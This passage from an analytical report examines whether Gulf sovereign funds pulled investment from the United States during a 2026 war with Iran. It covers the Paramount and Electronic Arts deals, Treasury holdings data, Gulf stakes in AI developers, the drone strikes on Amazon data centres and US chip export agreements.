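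Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery closed on 6 October at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt (Grantham-Philips (2026), *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*). Warner's shareholders received about $31.02 a share in cash (Parlevliet (2026), *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery Merger Closes*). Paramount had told regulators that it expected the Gulf funds to own nearly 50 percent of the combined company's equity, without voting rights. It also got permission for foreign investors to own up to 100 percent, in case it wanted more of their money later.

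The Gulf funds very probably paid, since they had signed and Paramount needed the cash at closing. But published accounts of the closing do not give the amount each fund transferred, and because of Ellison's guarantee, the closing alone does not prove that all three paid in full.

### PIF and Electronic Arts

The case that PIF paid is stronger for Electronic Arts (EA), the American video game company, because PIF was supplying most of the equity. PIF, the investment firm Silver Lake and Affinity Partners agreed in September 2025 to buy EA for $55 billion. The purchase closed on 4 August 2026 with $20 billion of debt, according to AP's *Video game giant Electronic Arts closes $55 billion go-private sale* (2026), which left about $35 billion for the buyers to provide. Reuters had put PIF's share at $30 billion, so the deal could hardly have closed without PIF's money unless someone else had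 taken over most of that share.

*Saudi-led consortium completes $55bn EA takeover* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the new owners bought EA's shares at $210 each and took the company off the stock exchange. PIF probably paid less than $30 billion in cash, because the buyers counted the EA shares it already owned as part of its contribution. Those shares were almost a tenth of the company and worth about $5 billion at that price, which would leave about $25 billion to pay in cash. PIF's head of international investments, Turqi Alnowaiser, stressed how well the fund knew EA after more than five years as a shareholder (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Electronic Arts Announces Completion of Acquisition by Saudi Public Investment Fund-Led Consortium*, 2026).

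The timing was bad for Saudi Arabia, whose oil income had probably dipped that summer. The EA and Paramount commitments totaled about $40 billion, roughly 4 percent of PIF's assets and more than 60 percent of the budget deficit the Saudi government expects for 2026. The fund and the government keep separate accounts, but the government could have used that money at home.

PIF did cut spending where no contract prevented it. In May, Axios' *The year that shook the Gulf* called its exit from LIV Golf the first major casualty of the kingdom "rationing cash". PIF had put more than $5 billion into the league since 2022 and could decline to pay for future seasons, but it had no similar freedom with EA. Its April decision to sign with Paramount is better evidence than the EA deal that Saudi investment plans had not changed, because PIF still had a choice.

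### Which promises needed a legal excuse

The Paramount and EA commitments come to $54 billion. The three aircraft deals add $115 billion if the airlines take every option, and Qatar's two drone agreements add about $3 billion. The total is $172 billion, less than 5 percent of the $3.6 trillion in the three pledges. The true total of binding contracts is uncertain because some of the aircraft may never become firm orders and there must be smaller contracts that the White House did not list. Even if it were twice as high, more than 90 percent of the pledged money would still depend on unsigned deals.

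The lawyers the Gulf official described were probably not looking for a way out of the trillion-dollar pledges, because a Gulf government that wanted to save money in March could have put off its next deal. It needed force majeure only for signed contracts, and the biggest of those were promises to pay money, which are the hardest obligations to escape.

A government could also invest more slowly without breaking its pledge. Most of the pledges, which Axios described in May as "in limbo", had never had a payment date. The White House published no yearly targets for the UAE's $1.4 trillion, so the country could invest very little in 2026 and still call its commitment firm. It might also count investments it already owns. *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported on such a claim in November, and Emirati investors probably made many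 of those investments long before the pledge. Unless the two governments agree on what counts, Washington could not show before the ten-year period ends in 2035 that the UAE had fallen short, and it might not be able to show it even then.

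## Whether Gulf money left the United States

Gulf sovereign wealth funds kept investing in the United States during the war at roughly their 2025 rate, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE sold about $34 billion of other American assets. In March, the official who spoke to Mills and colleagues had raised the possibility of reversed pledges, asset sales and a review of sponsorships. Some sales and cuts followed, but they were small compared with the Gulf states' US holdings. By early December, no Gulf government was publicly known to have invoked force majeure against an American investment contract.

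### New deals in 2026

Global SWF (2026), a research firm that tracks state-owned investors, counted $53.9 billion of new investment by Gulf funds in 108 deals between January and June, which it called a record. Almost half of the money went to the United States. China was second with 17 percent, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). In October, Martin (2026) reported in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* that Global SWF expected $136 billion for the full year and that the United States was still receiving nearly half.

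The count shows no obvious dip when the war began. Semafor put the first quarter, of which only March was wartime, at about $25 billion, which leaves about $29 billion for the second. According to Fortune (2026), the five biggest spenders invested almost $26 billion in March, April and May, a faster pace than their average over the five years before the war. Large deals take months to negotiate, so many of these were probably under way before the first strikes. Global SWF's head expected a slowdown if the war dragged on. But the forecast was still high in October, after seven months of war, so older deals probably don't explain all of the spending.

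Global SWF saw no sign of a slowdown in the first half of the year at any of the seven main Gulf funds, including Qatar's QIA and Kuwait's KIA, whose governments had lost most of their export income. Under the budget explanation, those two funds would have cut back first, so this finding counts against it, at least for the early months of the war.

### The comparison with 2025

| Period | Invested | Deals | Share going to the United States |
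|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | $56.3 billion | 97 | More than a third |
| All of 2025 | $119 billion or $126 billion | – | Most |
| January–June 2026 | $53.9 billion | 108 | Almost half |
| All of 2026 (October forecast) | $136 billion | – | Nearly half so far |

All four rows use Global SWF data, but they do not cover exactly the same investors. The total for the first nine months of 2025, from Arab News' *Gulf funds lead global deals as MENA sovereign assets head to $8.8tn* (2025), covers the whole Middle East and North Africa. The American share of that total comes from Particle.news' *Abu Dhabi-Led MENA Sovereign Funds Deploy $56.3 Billion*, an automated news summary. For the full year, Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* reported $126 billion for the seven main Gulf funds, and Aletihad (2026) reported $119 billion.

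The American share for 2025 rose in the last quarter, so the difference between the first and third rows does not show that the funds turned sharply towards the United States during the war. Patterson writes that most of the $119 billion went to the United States, and lists PIF's nearly $29 billion purchase of Electronic Arts among the year's deals. That puts the American total for 2025 at $60 billion or more. If the forecast is right, the United States will attract nearly half of $136 billion in 2026, or a little under $68 billion, which is about as much Gulf money as in 2025.

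This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the pressure explanation. A government that wanted to punish or alarm Washington would have cut American deals first, and the American share of Gulf investment would have fallen well below its 2025 level.

The forecast calls for some caution because it depends on about $82 billion of deals in the second half of the year, about 50% more than in the first. Martin also calls $136 billion the second-highest total on record, but Gulf News described 2025's $126 billion as the highest ever, which would make $136 billion a new record. Global SWF may have raised its 2025 figure since then, or the forecast may include more funds.

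### What Global SWF counts

Global SWF adds up what the funds commit to new deals but does not subtract what they sell, so a fund that bought a $5 billion company and sold $5 billion of shares would add $5 billion to the total. The count also leaves out central banks, which hold much of the Gulf's US government debt, and probably misses routine trading in publicly listed shares and bonds.

The date of a deal can also differ from the date of payment. The Electronic Arts deal was evidently counted in the 2025 figures, although PIF and its partners did not complete the purchase until August 2026. The $24 billion for Paramount must fall outside the first half of 2026, because almost half of $53.9 billion is about $26 billion, and that sum also had to cover funding rounds for Anthropic and xAI.

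A few very large deals can therefore move an annual total by a fifth or more. According to a different count in S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026), the value of deals backed by sovereign funds worldwide nearly tripled, from $67 billion in 2024 to $199.9 billion by mid-December 2025, while the number of deals rose only from 133 to 150.

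### Sales of American assets

The US Treasury publishes monthly estimates of the American shares, bonds and bank deposits that foreigners hold. Callen used them to calculate that Saudi Arabia sold $19 billion of US financial assets between the start of the war and May, and the UAE sold $15 billion. Kuwait's holdings rose by $40 billion over the same period, largely because the assets it already owned became more valuable.

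The value of a country's holdings can change because its investors buy or sell, or because prices move. The UAE sold $15 billion, but rising prices left its holdings worth slightly more at the end of the period than at the start. Holdings can also fall in value despite net purchases, because existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise. In September 2026, foreigners bought a net $80.7 billion of US government bonds and notes, but the value of all foreign holdings of US government debt fell by $75.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Foreign Treasury Holdings Fall $75.5 Billion Despite September Net Purchases* (2026).

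The UAE sold and Kuwait did not, although Kuwait lost a far larger share of its income. That is the opposite of what one would expect if budget needs drove the sales. Kuwait may have avoided selling partly because it could borrow and because the law limits withdrawals from its main savings. The Emirati sales are harder to explain by need and could be ordinary portfolio changes, since they amount to about half of 1 percent of what Emirati state funds manage. Qatar also had a strong budget reason to sell, but it is not in the comparison because the Treasury publishes full monthly data only for the other three states.

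Together the Saudi and Emirati sales equal less than 3 percent of the $1.3 trillion of US securities that the six GCC countries held in June 2025. Callen calls the sales modest and thinks they are probably "a bump in the road".

### The monthly Treasury figures

Journalists tend to follow a narrower number, each country's holdings of US government debt, known as Treasuries. Saudi Arabia's holdings fell from $160.4 billion at the end of February to $140.1 billion at the end of April. The drop looks less like a wartime sell-off in the longer series from *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Long-Term and Short-Term Treasury Securities* (2026), published on FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The table shows that series beside Saudi holdings of all long-term American securities, including shares, from FRED's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of All U.S. Long-Term Securities*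 (2026). Both columns include long-term Treasuries, so they cannot be added together. The May figure for Treasuries is from Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ups US Treasury holdings, remains Middle East’s largest* (2026).

| End of month | Saudi holdings of Treasuries ($ billion) | Saudi holdings of all long-term US securities ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 149.5 | 342.5 |
| January 2026 | 134.8 | 343.4 |
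| February 2026 | 160.4 | 323.3 |
| March 2026 | 149.6 | 324.2 |
| April 2026 | 140.1 | 334.5 |
| May 2026 | 140.3 | 343.4 |

Saudi Treasury holdings jumped by almost $26 billion to a peak in February, while long-term securities fell by $20 billion. Callen explains that Saudi investors moved into short-term Treasuries that month and switched back into shares in March and April. Nearly all of the April fall was in short-term debt, according to TRENDS MENA. By the end of May, the kingdom held more Treasuries than in January and almost exactly the same value of long-term securities, though rising prices had helped.

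Saudi Arabia was not obviously running out of dollars either. Its central bank's foreign reserves rose to a six-year high of $497 billion in March, while the kingdom's US Treasury holdings fell by nearly $11 billion, according to Semafor. The UAE's Treasury holdings fell from $119.9 billion in February to $114.1 billion in March, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, UAE cut US Treasury holdings in March* (2026), but had recovered to $118.6 billion by May.

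Saudi holdings of US Treasuries edged up again in June to $142.5 billion, 9 percent more than a year earlier (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s US Treasury holdings rise 1.6% to $142.5bn* (2026)). The newest figures, published in November, show that Saudi and UAE holdings both fell in September (Arab News' *Saudi and UAE holdings of US Treasuries fall in September* (2026)). Total foreign holdings lost value that month despite net buying, so the decline alone does not establish that either country sold Treasuries.

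### Money that passes through other countries

The Treasury records an asset under the country where its legal owner is registered. If a Saudi fund sets up a company in Luxembourg and that company buys American shares, the shares count as Luxembourg's. Investors from all over the world do this, often for tax or legal reasons. The US Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities* lists holdings of $453.1 billion for the Cayman Islands and $434.2 billion for Luxembourg in June 2026, each more than three times Saudi Arabia's.

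Callen cites earlier estimates that the official data could understate Saudi Arabia's US assets by more than $100 billion, and calculates that the gap for the whole GCC could exceed $400 billion, many times the wartime sales. Gulf investors could have sold another $34 billion, or bought as much, through offshore companies without changing the official figures for their own countries.

The Treasury data also exclude direct investment, in which the investor takes a lasting stake and some control. A takeover such as that of Electronic Arts would normally appear in separate statistics published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

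### How record deals and asset sales can both be true

Suppose a Gulf fund owns $100 billion of American shares. It sells $10 billion of them, and the remaining $90 billion rise by 10 percent to $99 billion. It then uses $8 billion of the proceeds to buy a stake in a private American company through Luxembourg, and sends the other $2 billion home.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Global SWF's count | $8 billion of new investment in the United States |
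| Treasury data, net sales | $10 billion sold by the fund's home country |
| Treasury data, value of holdings | Down $1 billion, from $100 billion to $99 billion |
| Money actually taken out of the United States | $2 billion |

Each of these numbers is correct, and a journalist could write a headline about record investment or heavy selling from the same transactions. The real Gulf figures probably combine several such movements, because different institutions make them. Patterson notes that the region's central banks favour Treasuries and other assets that are easy to sell, while the sovereign funds have moved towards private companies and direct stakes. A country's central bank could be selling in the same month that one of its sovereign funds signs a deal.

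The mismatch is also older than the war. In the 13 months before it began, the American assets of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE grew by $114 billion, but Callen found that the whole increase came from higher prices and that the three countries together had sold slightly more than they bought. Separate official data showed little new Gulf direct investment in the United States in 2025, even though Global SWF was counting record deals that year and the three governments were promising trillions. The gap between the two sources in 2026 therefore does not by itself show that the war changed anyone's plans.

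None of these sources is enough to determine how much money returned to the Gulf. The funds would have to publish their sales and withdrawals alongside their purchases, including those made through offshore companies.

Gulf spending on American goods fell, which matters because much of what the White House called investment in 2025 was purchases. Callen found that US goods exports to the GCC were 30 percent lower in March to May than a year earlier, with declines ranging from 22 percent for the UAE to 70 percent for Bahrain. But ships could not easily reach most Gulf ports in those months, so the drop is weak evidence that Gulf buyers wanted to spend less.

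### Whether the cuts were planned before the war

The largest announced change came from Saudi Arabia's PIF. In April its governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said that international investments would fall from 30 to 20 percent of the fund's total. On assets of $925 billion, that would be a drop from about $278 billion to $185 billion. But PIF could also reach 20 percent without selling foreign assets, by keeping them at $278 billion and putting all new money into Saudi Arabia until the fund had grown to about $1.4 trillion.

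This may be how Al-Rumayyan could also say that the fund would not reduce its international commitments. The Financial Times' *How the Iran war put billions of Gulf-backed dealmaking in doubt* reported that PIF had planned the new strategy before the fighting, though he conceded that the war had added "more pressure to reposition some priorities". Mogielnicki's October article for the Arab Gulf States Institute, *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, also reported that PIF was already rethinking its portfolio, particularly the cost of giant projects such as Neom.

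The direction of the strategy therefore predates the war, but PIF may have set the 20 percent target after the fighting began. It announced the target in the second month of the war, and nobody has published an earlier draft that would show whether the figure was the same in February.

The end of funding for LIV Golf is a less clear case. Saudi Arabia confirmed in late April that it would stop paying for the league after the 2026 season. That fits PIF's existing strategy of narrowing its focus, and such an expensive league was an obvious candidate for cuts. But there is no public evidence that PIF had decided to leave before 28 February, and the war may have led it to drop a project whose future was already in doubt. LIV also holds tournaments in many countries, so leaving it was not a decision about the United States in particular.

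Saudi Arabia withdrew its $200 million gift to New York's Metropolitan Opera in the same month. The timing is the best evidence for a link to the war, since neither PIF's strategy nor its investment targets would have required the withdrawal. The gift was also easy to cut, because cancelling it meant giving up no asset or expected return. It equals about 0.3 percent of the deficit the Saudi government expects for 2026, so cancelling it made almost no difference to the budget, though the decision suggests that officials were looking for savings everywhere.

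All three decisions are Saudi, although the war hurt Qatar and Kuwait far more. Saudi Arabia had a deficit and overstretched domestic projects before the war, so the fighting probably sped up cuts it would have made anyway.

Abu Dhabi made smaller adjustments. L'imad, its newest large fund, plans to invest billions in port infrastructure outside the Strait of Hormuz, a domestic investment prompted by the war. Mogielnicki notes that investing at home would be a major change in role for the $1.1 trillion Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which has virtually no domestic assets.

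Mubadala had 44 percent of its portfolio in the United States, including more than 80 direct investments (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*). In October it said it would keep investing $39 billion a year while increasing its investment in China, South Korea, India and Japan (Rahman, 2026, *Mubadala to maintain annual investment of $39bn with Asia in focus*). If the total stays the same and Asia gets more, somewhere else must get less, and the United States is the largest candidate. New money would then shift away from the United States gradually, which would be well short of a withdrawal.

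### No known force majeure claim against an American investment

No Gulf government or sovereign fund had publicly invoked force majeure against a US investment contract by early December 2026, nine months after the Financial Times reported that lawyers were looking into it. The well-documented force majeure declarations in the Gulf came from energy and industrial companies, above all QatarEnergy, that could not deliver their products.

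For the largest deals, this silence is fairly strong evidence. The Paramount and Electronic Arts deals both closed, and a Gulf fund's refusal to pay billions of dollars to a listed American company would have been hard to hide from the company's shareholders and regulators. An airline's attempt to get out of a big Boeing order would probably have become public too.

The lack of a public record is much weaker evidence about smaller contracts. Private investment funds rarely disclose their investors, and their agreements often send disputes to confidential arbitration. Notices that only reserved an investor's rights, and delays agreed privately with a fund manager, would have left no public trace.

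## What the review meant for American AI companies

American AI companies kept raising money from Gulf investors after the Financial Times reported the review in March, and no Gulf fund has publicly withdrawn from any of them. The war harmed them more than the review did. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and the UAE redesigned its largest AI campus to make it harder to hit.

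The Gulf states are linked to the American AI industry in two ways. Gulf funds send money to the United States by buying stakes in American developers and data centres. American companies also build data centres in the Gulf and sell chips and cloud services there, so Gulf spending on those projects pays for local buildings and imported hardware. A Gulf government short of cash could cut its foreign stakes and still keep building at home.

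### Gulf stakes in American developers

MGX, an Abu Dhabi company founded in 2024 to invest in AI, is the most active Gulf investor in American AI. It is also a partner of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank in Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre venture. The sums in the table are the totals raised from all investors, not the Gulf share.

| Date | Funding round or venture | Total | Gulf investors |
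|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | MGX |
| December 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | MGX, QIA and others |
| January 2025 | Stargate | $500 billion planned | MGX, reportedly about $7 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | QIA |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | MGX, QIA, and Saudi Arabia's Humain with $3 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | MGX, QIA |
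| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | MGX |

Developers rarely publish what each investor paid, so most of the Gulf stakes have no public price. In the last round, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had already committed $110 billion of the $122 billion, so MGX and the other investors together put in at most about $12 billion.

OpenAI closed that round on 31 March, in the fifth week of the war. MGX had probably agreed to invest before the fighting began, but the next big purchase came in June. Just before SpaceX's stock market listing, Gulf funds ordered billions of dollars of shares in the company, which had bought xAI in February, according to Hancock (2026), in *U.S.-Iran interim deal*. The listing also made it easier for Gulf investors in xAI to raise cash, because they could eventually sell their SpaceX shares on the open market, but the funds were trying to buy more.

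In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a further OpenAI round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Talks can fail, so this is weaker evidence than the earlier deals. But at about the same time, eight months after the review became public, OpenAI was signing agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies.

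### Would less Gulf money mean more debt?

The big technology companies were spending so heavily on AI that they needed outside capital. Patterson worried in May that if they got less equity from the Gulf, they might borrow more, which would make investors doubt their finances and push down their share prices. Because these companies make up so much of the American stock market, the fall could also lower other share prices and consumer confidence.

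Her example is Meta, whose shares fell more than 20 percent in a week after it announced a $30 billion bond issue in October 2025. Meta had also just raised its spending forecast, so debt was not the only reason for the fall. But the example shows that investors were nervous about the cost of AI months before the war.

In an April podcast with Mallaby, Patterson called the possible effect "incremental" and did not expect it to bring down American markets, but thought that a cut of a quarter or a third in Gulf investment would matter a great deal. The table applies a one-third cut to Global SWF's October forecast. The Amazon figure comes from Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

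| Measure | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Gulf fund investment in all countries and industries, 2026 forecast | 136 |
| Part going to the United States | About 68 |
| A one-third cut in the American part | About 23 |
| Meta's October 2025 bond issue | 30 |
| Amazon's planned capital spending, 2026 | 220 |

Even if the whole cut fell on AI companies and they replaced all of it with borrowing, their extra debt would be smaller than Meta's bond issue. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the $68 billion covers every industry. If it includes the $24 billion for Paramount, at most $44 billion is left for AI and everything else, a fifth of what Amazon alone plans to spend.

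The comparison is less reassuring for OpenAI and other developers that depend on investors. Amazon can pay for much of its building from its own sales, and its cloud business alone had annualized revenue of $169 billion in the second quarter. A developer that spends more than it earns can't rely on sales in this way. Mallaby said in the podcast that a moderate overall withdrawal could do disproportionate damage if it were concentrated in one type of private asset.

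Patterson saw no other sovereign money ready to replace the Gulf's. Japan, Norway and Singapore invest differently or have less to invest. But a developer could also raise money from other kinds of investors. It could sell shares to the public, as SpaceX did, and Hancock reported in June that investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. It could also take money from its suppliers, as OpenAI did from Amazon and Nvidia. If Amazon then borrowed to pay for its stake, Patterson's mechanism would still operate, but indirectly.

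The war has not really tested her argument, because Gulf investment in the United States held up. AI companies were already borrowing more before the first strikes, so their 2026 debts are not evidence that Gulf investors pulled back.

### American computing projects in the Gulf

The largest project is in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025, G42, the emirate's state-backed AI company, began work with American partners on a one-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building a cluster there for OpenAI called Stargate UAE, which is separate from the American Stargate venture that MGX helped fund.

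Microsoft's ties with G42 are older. The company invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and has since promised to spend much more on data centres in the UAE. Because this money flows from an American company into the Gulf, a Gulf government could not save money by cancelling the investment.

In Saudi Arabia, the main partner is Humain, an AI company owned by PIF. Humain said in 2025 that Nvidia would supply it with up to 600,000 chips over three years. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that by September 2026 Humain was planning more than six gigawatts of capacity and said the work was on schedule despite the war. It also wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. This is consistent with the kingdom's rationing of its own cash at the time, but data-centre companies often share their costs with investors in peacetime too.

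Qatar's largest partnership is with Brookfield, a Canadian investment company. Brookfield confirmed after the war began that its $20 billion data-centre plan with QIA would go ahead, which CSIS took as a sign that long-term sovereign money was not being withdrawn. That inference is reasonable for projects in the Gulf but weaker for Qatari investment in the United States, since a fund that was bringing money home might well spend it on data centres in the Gulf.

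### The strikes on Amazon

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app went down, though the bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming AWS, according to The Stack.

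How much a customer lost depended largely on where it kept copies of its data. AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into several "availability zones" with separate buildings and power supplies. This protects customers against a fire or power cut in one zone, but drones can hit several zones in the same region. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, restored its services by moving them overnight to other AWS regions, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that AWS advised other customers to leave the UAE region and suspended some billing there.

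On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones. The Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Haranas reported that most customers had by then restored operations elsewhere and that AWS was working to replace the damaged equipment, so Amazon had not abandoned either country.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. According to CSIS, Iran also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it considered legitimate targets, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle facilities. Gulf leaders had hoped that American data centres would give Washington another reason to defend their countries, but in this war the centres also gave Iran more American targets within easy range.

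### What the war did to planned data centres

Before the war, the UAE could connect a 100-megawatt data centre in about 22 months, slightly faster than the two years it took in the United States, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The article estimates that a data centre in the UAE would probably become less profitable than one in the United States if the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs other than computer equipment by 10 percent, and added a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital cost. For example, the premium on a $4 billion data centre would be $20 million a year.

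Some developers did hold back, including Pure Data Centre Group, a British company that paused its planned investments in the Middle East because of the uncertainty, Tech Newsday reported. The headlines in March had instead predicted that Gulf investors would hold back money from projects abroad.

In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the five-gigawatt campus (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Instead of one site covering ten square miles, it would build a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). Less than a week earlier, Al-Eqtisadiah had reported that state-backed companies were still working on the campus. Both reports could be true if builders were finishing the first part while planners moved the later parts elsewhere.

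EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (26 October 2026) reported that G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4 percent of the planned five gigawatts, to start operating in 2026. Opening on time would show that the war had not stopped the first phase, but the redesign affects most of the capacity.

### Why the Gulf states protected their AI investments

A Gulf state risked more by cutting AI investments than by ending its funding for a golf league, because its data centres depended on American chips and the US government controlled their export. Chinese chips were a poor substitute, and buying them could have revived American worries about G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei.

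The Trump administration had tied chip sales to investment. Under a preliminary agreement in May 2025, the UAE could buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year while investing in the United States, with each side matching the other dollar for dollar, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, according to Just Security. If the UAE had cut its American investments in March 2026, it would have put its chip supply at risk.

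Approved chip exports were already far below what the Gulf states wanted. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. For Humain, that was about 6 percent of the 600,000 it had advertised. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, so at the same ratio the five-gigawatt campus would need about 1.75 million.

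| Country | Chips in the original plans | Approved in November 2025 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 a year | Up to 35,000 for G42 | No licence needed for the government and approved companies since July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 over three years, for Humain | Up to 35,000 for Humain | No licence exemption like the UAE's when that rule took effect |
| Qatar | No comparable public figure | None announced | Up to 300,000 through 2028, under the November 2026 agreement |

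On 10 July, the US lifted the licence requirement on advanced chips for G42 and for American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE still had reasons not to cut its investment. MGX, which holds many of the Emirati stakes in American AI, still needed licences, and the Commerce Department promised only to "favorably review" its applications. MGX therefore had a particular reason to stay on good terms with the US government. A later administration could also withdraw the exemption.

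The Gulf states' need for chips makes the AI deals weaker evidence about their budgets, because a government under real financial strain might protect those deals and cut elsewhere. This dependence also weakens the explanation that the review was meant as pressure, at least for AI. The Gulf states may also have wanted the investment returns. SpaceX's value passed $2 trillion when it listed, and its early Gulf investors made a great deal of money.

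Some Gulf investors were also funding alternatives to American companies. MGX put more money into a Paris data-centre project anchored by the French developer Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in Pasqal, a French quantum-computing company. Just Security interprets both investments as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese industries. The money did not necessarily come out of American deals, but the investments would give the UAE and Saudi Arabia other partners if Washington restricted chips again.

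### The agreement with Qatar

On 23 November 2026, the United States agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's term for advanced AI). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The agreement sets rules for physical security, remote access and checks on customers.

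The ceiling of 300,000 chips is more than eight times what the department approved for either G42 or Humain a year earlier. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) called the arrangement an "order", but the announcement describes permission to export, and Qatar and the American companies could buy fewer chips or none. At the ratio of power to chips in the 2025 approvals, 300,000 chips would need about 860 megawatts of data-centre capacity, though newer chips may need more power.

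The two governments also signed an AI partnership that week at their strategic dialogue in Washington. The partnership is meant to ease access to advanced technology and encourage investment in both directions, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026). It seems to be separate from the chip agreement, since an American under secretary of state took part in the signing, while the Commerce Department announced the chip agreement. Neither announcement gives a sum that Qatar must invest in the United States, although the department mentioned the $1.2 trillion pledge of 2025.

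Qatar had lost most of its gas income by then, so the agreement is good evidence that it had not given up on American AI. It is weaker evidence that Qatar could afford its earlier plans. The department values the potential exports at tens of billions of dollars, but two-thirds of the chips are for data centres run by American companies, which may buy those chips themselves. How much Qatar pays will depend on how many chips QAI orders and how much QIA contributes to the American-run sites.

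## How Washington reacted

The White House heard about the Gulf states' financial problems in March, and by late April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was publicly discussing emergency dollars for them. Neither side has announced an agreement since. In May and again in August, Trump called off strikes on Iran after Gulf leaders asked him to. He cited the negotiations with Iran and the Gulf leaders' preference for a deal, and did not mention Gulf investment in the United States.

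### Private alarm and public praise in March

An adviser to a Gulf government told the Financial Times that a possible review had caught the White House's attention. The adviser, whose Gulf government role Harici also noted, was describing Washington from the outside. An adviser who hoped the review would worry Trump had a reason to say that it already did. The remark also does not show whether anyone in the White House acted on the possibility of a review.

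On 26 March, Politico quoted a former administration official who knew about internal discussions as saying that Gulf states had warned they were "a couple weeks away from having to repatriate tens of billions of dollars" from the United States. The warning had "really freaked people out", the official said, because a withdrawal would be destabilising and would contradict Trump's investment goals. Raw Story's *Trump admin 'freaked out' as Iran war threatens to pull plug* correctly described the source as a former official. AlterNet's *Trump admin 'really freaked out' by hundreds of billions* left out "former" and turned tens of billions into hundreds. Neither article included a reply from the White House.

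The phrase "having to" suggests that the governments were running out of cash rather than threatening to punish Washington, though they could still have expected the warning to influence Trump. Two weeks from the report would have been about 9 April. Saudi and Emirati investors had sold about $34 billion of American financial assets by May, so the amount was realistic, but nobody has shown how much of that money returned to Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

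Trump publicly praised five Gulf states for their "bravery" at a PIF-sponsored event in Miami on 27 March and called the Saudi crown prince a "warrior", according to *Gulf allies privately make case to keep fighting* (Madhani, Magdy and colleagues, 2026). He said the five states had not expected Iran to attack them and had since become "very powerfully aligned" with the United States.

Three days later, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, whether Arab countries would help pay for the war. She said that Trump had the idea and would be "quite interested" in calling on them to do so, according to L'Orient Today's *Trump interested in calling on Arab states to help pay* (2026). She did not announce a request or name an amount. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had each contributed about $16 billion to the cost of the 1991 Gulf War. The United States had fought that war to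 free Kuwait, but in 2026 it had attacked Iran against the advice of some Gulf governments.

Leavitt's answer is hard to reconcile with the panic Politico described. If the White House believed Gulf governments were about to pull out tens of billions of dollars, asking them to pay for the war would have made the problem worse. She may have been improvising, or Trump may not have been among those who were worried.

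### How a dollar swap works

In April the discussion turned to whether the United States should lend the Gulf states dollars through a swap line. A swap line lets one country's central bank exchange its currency for another country's and reverse the exchange later (Fitzgerald 2026, *What are currency swap lines and how do they work?*).

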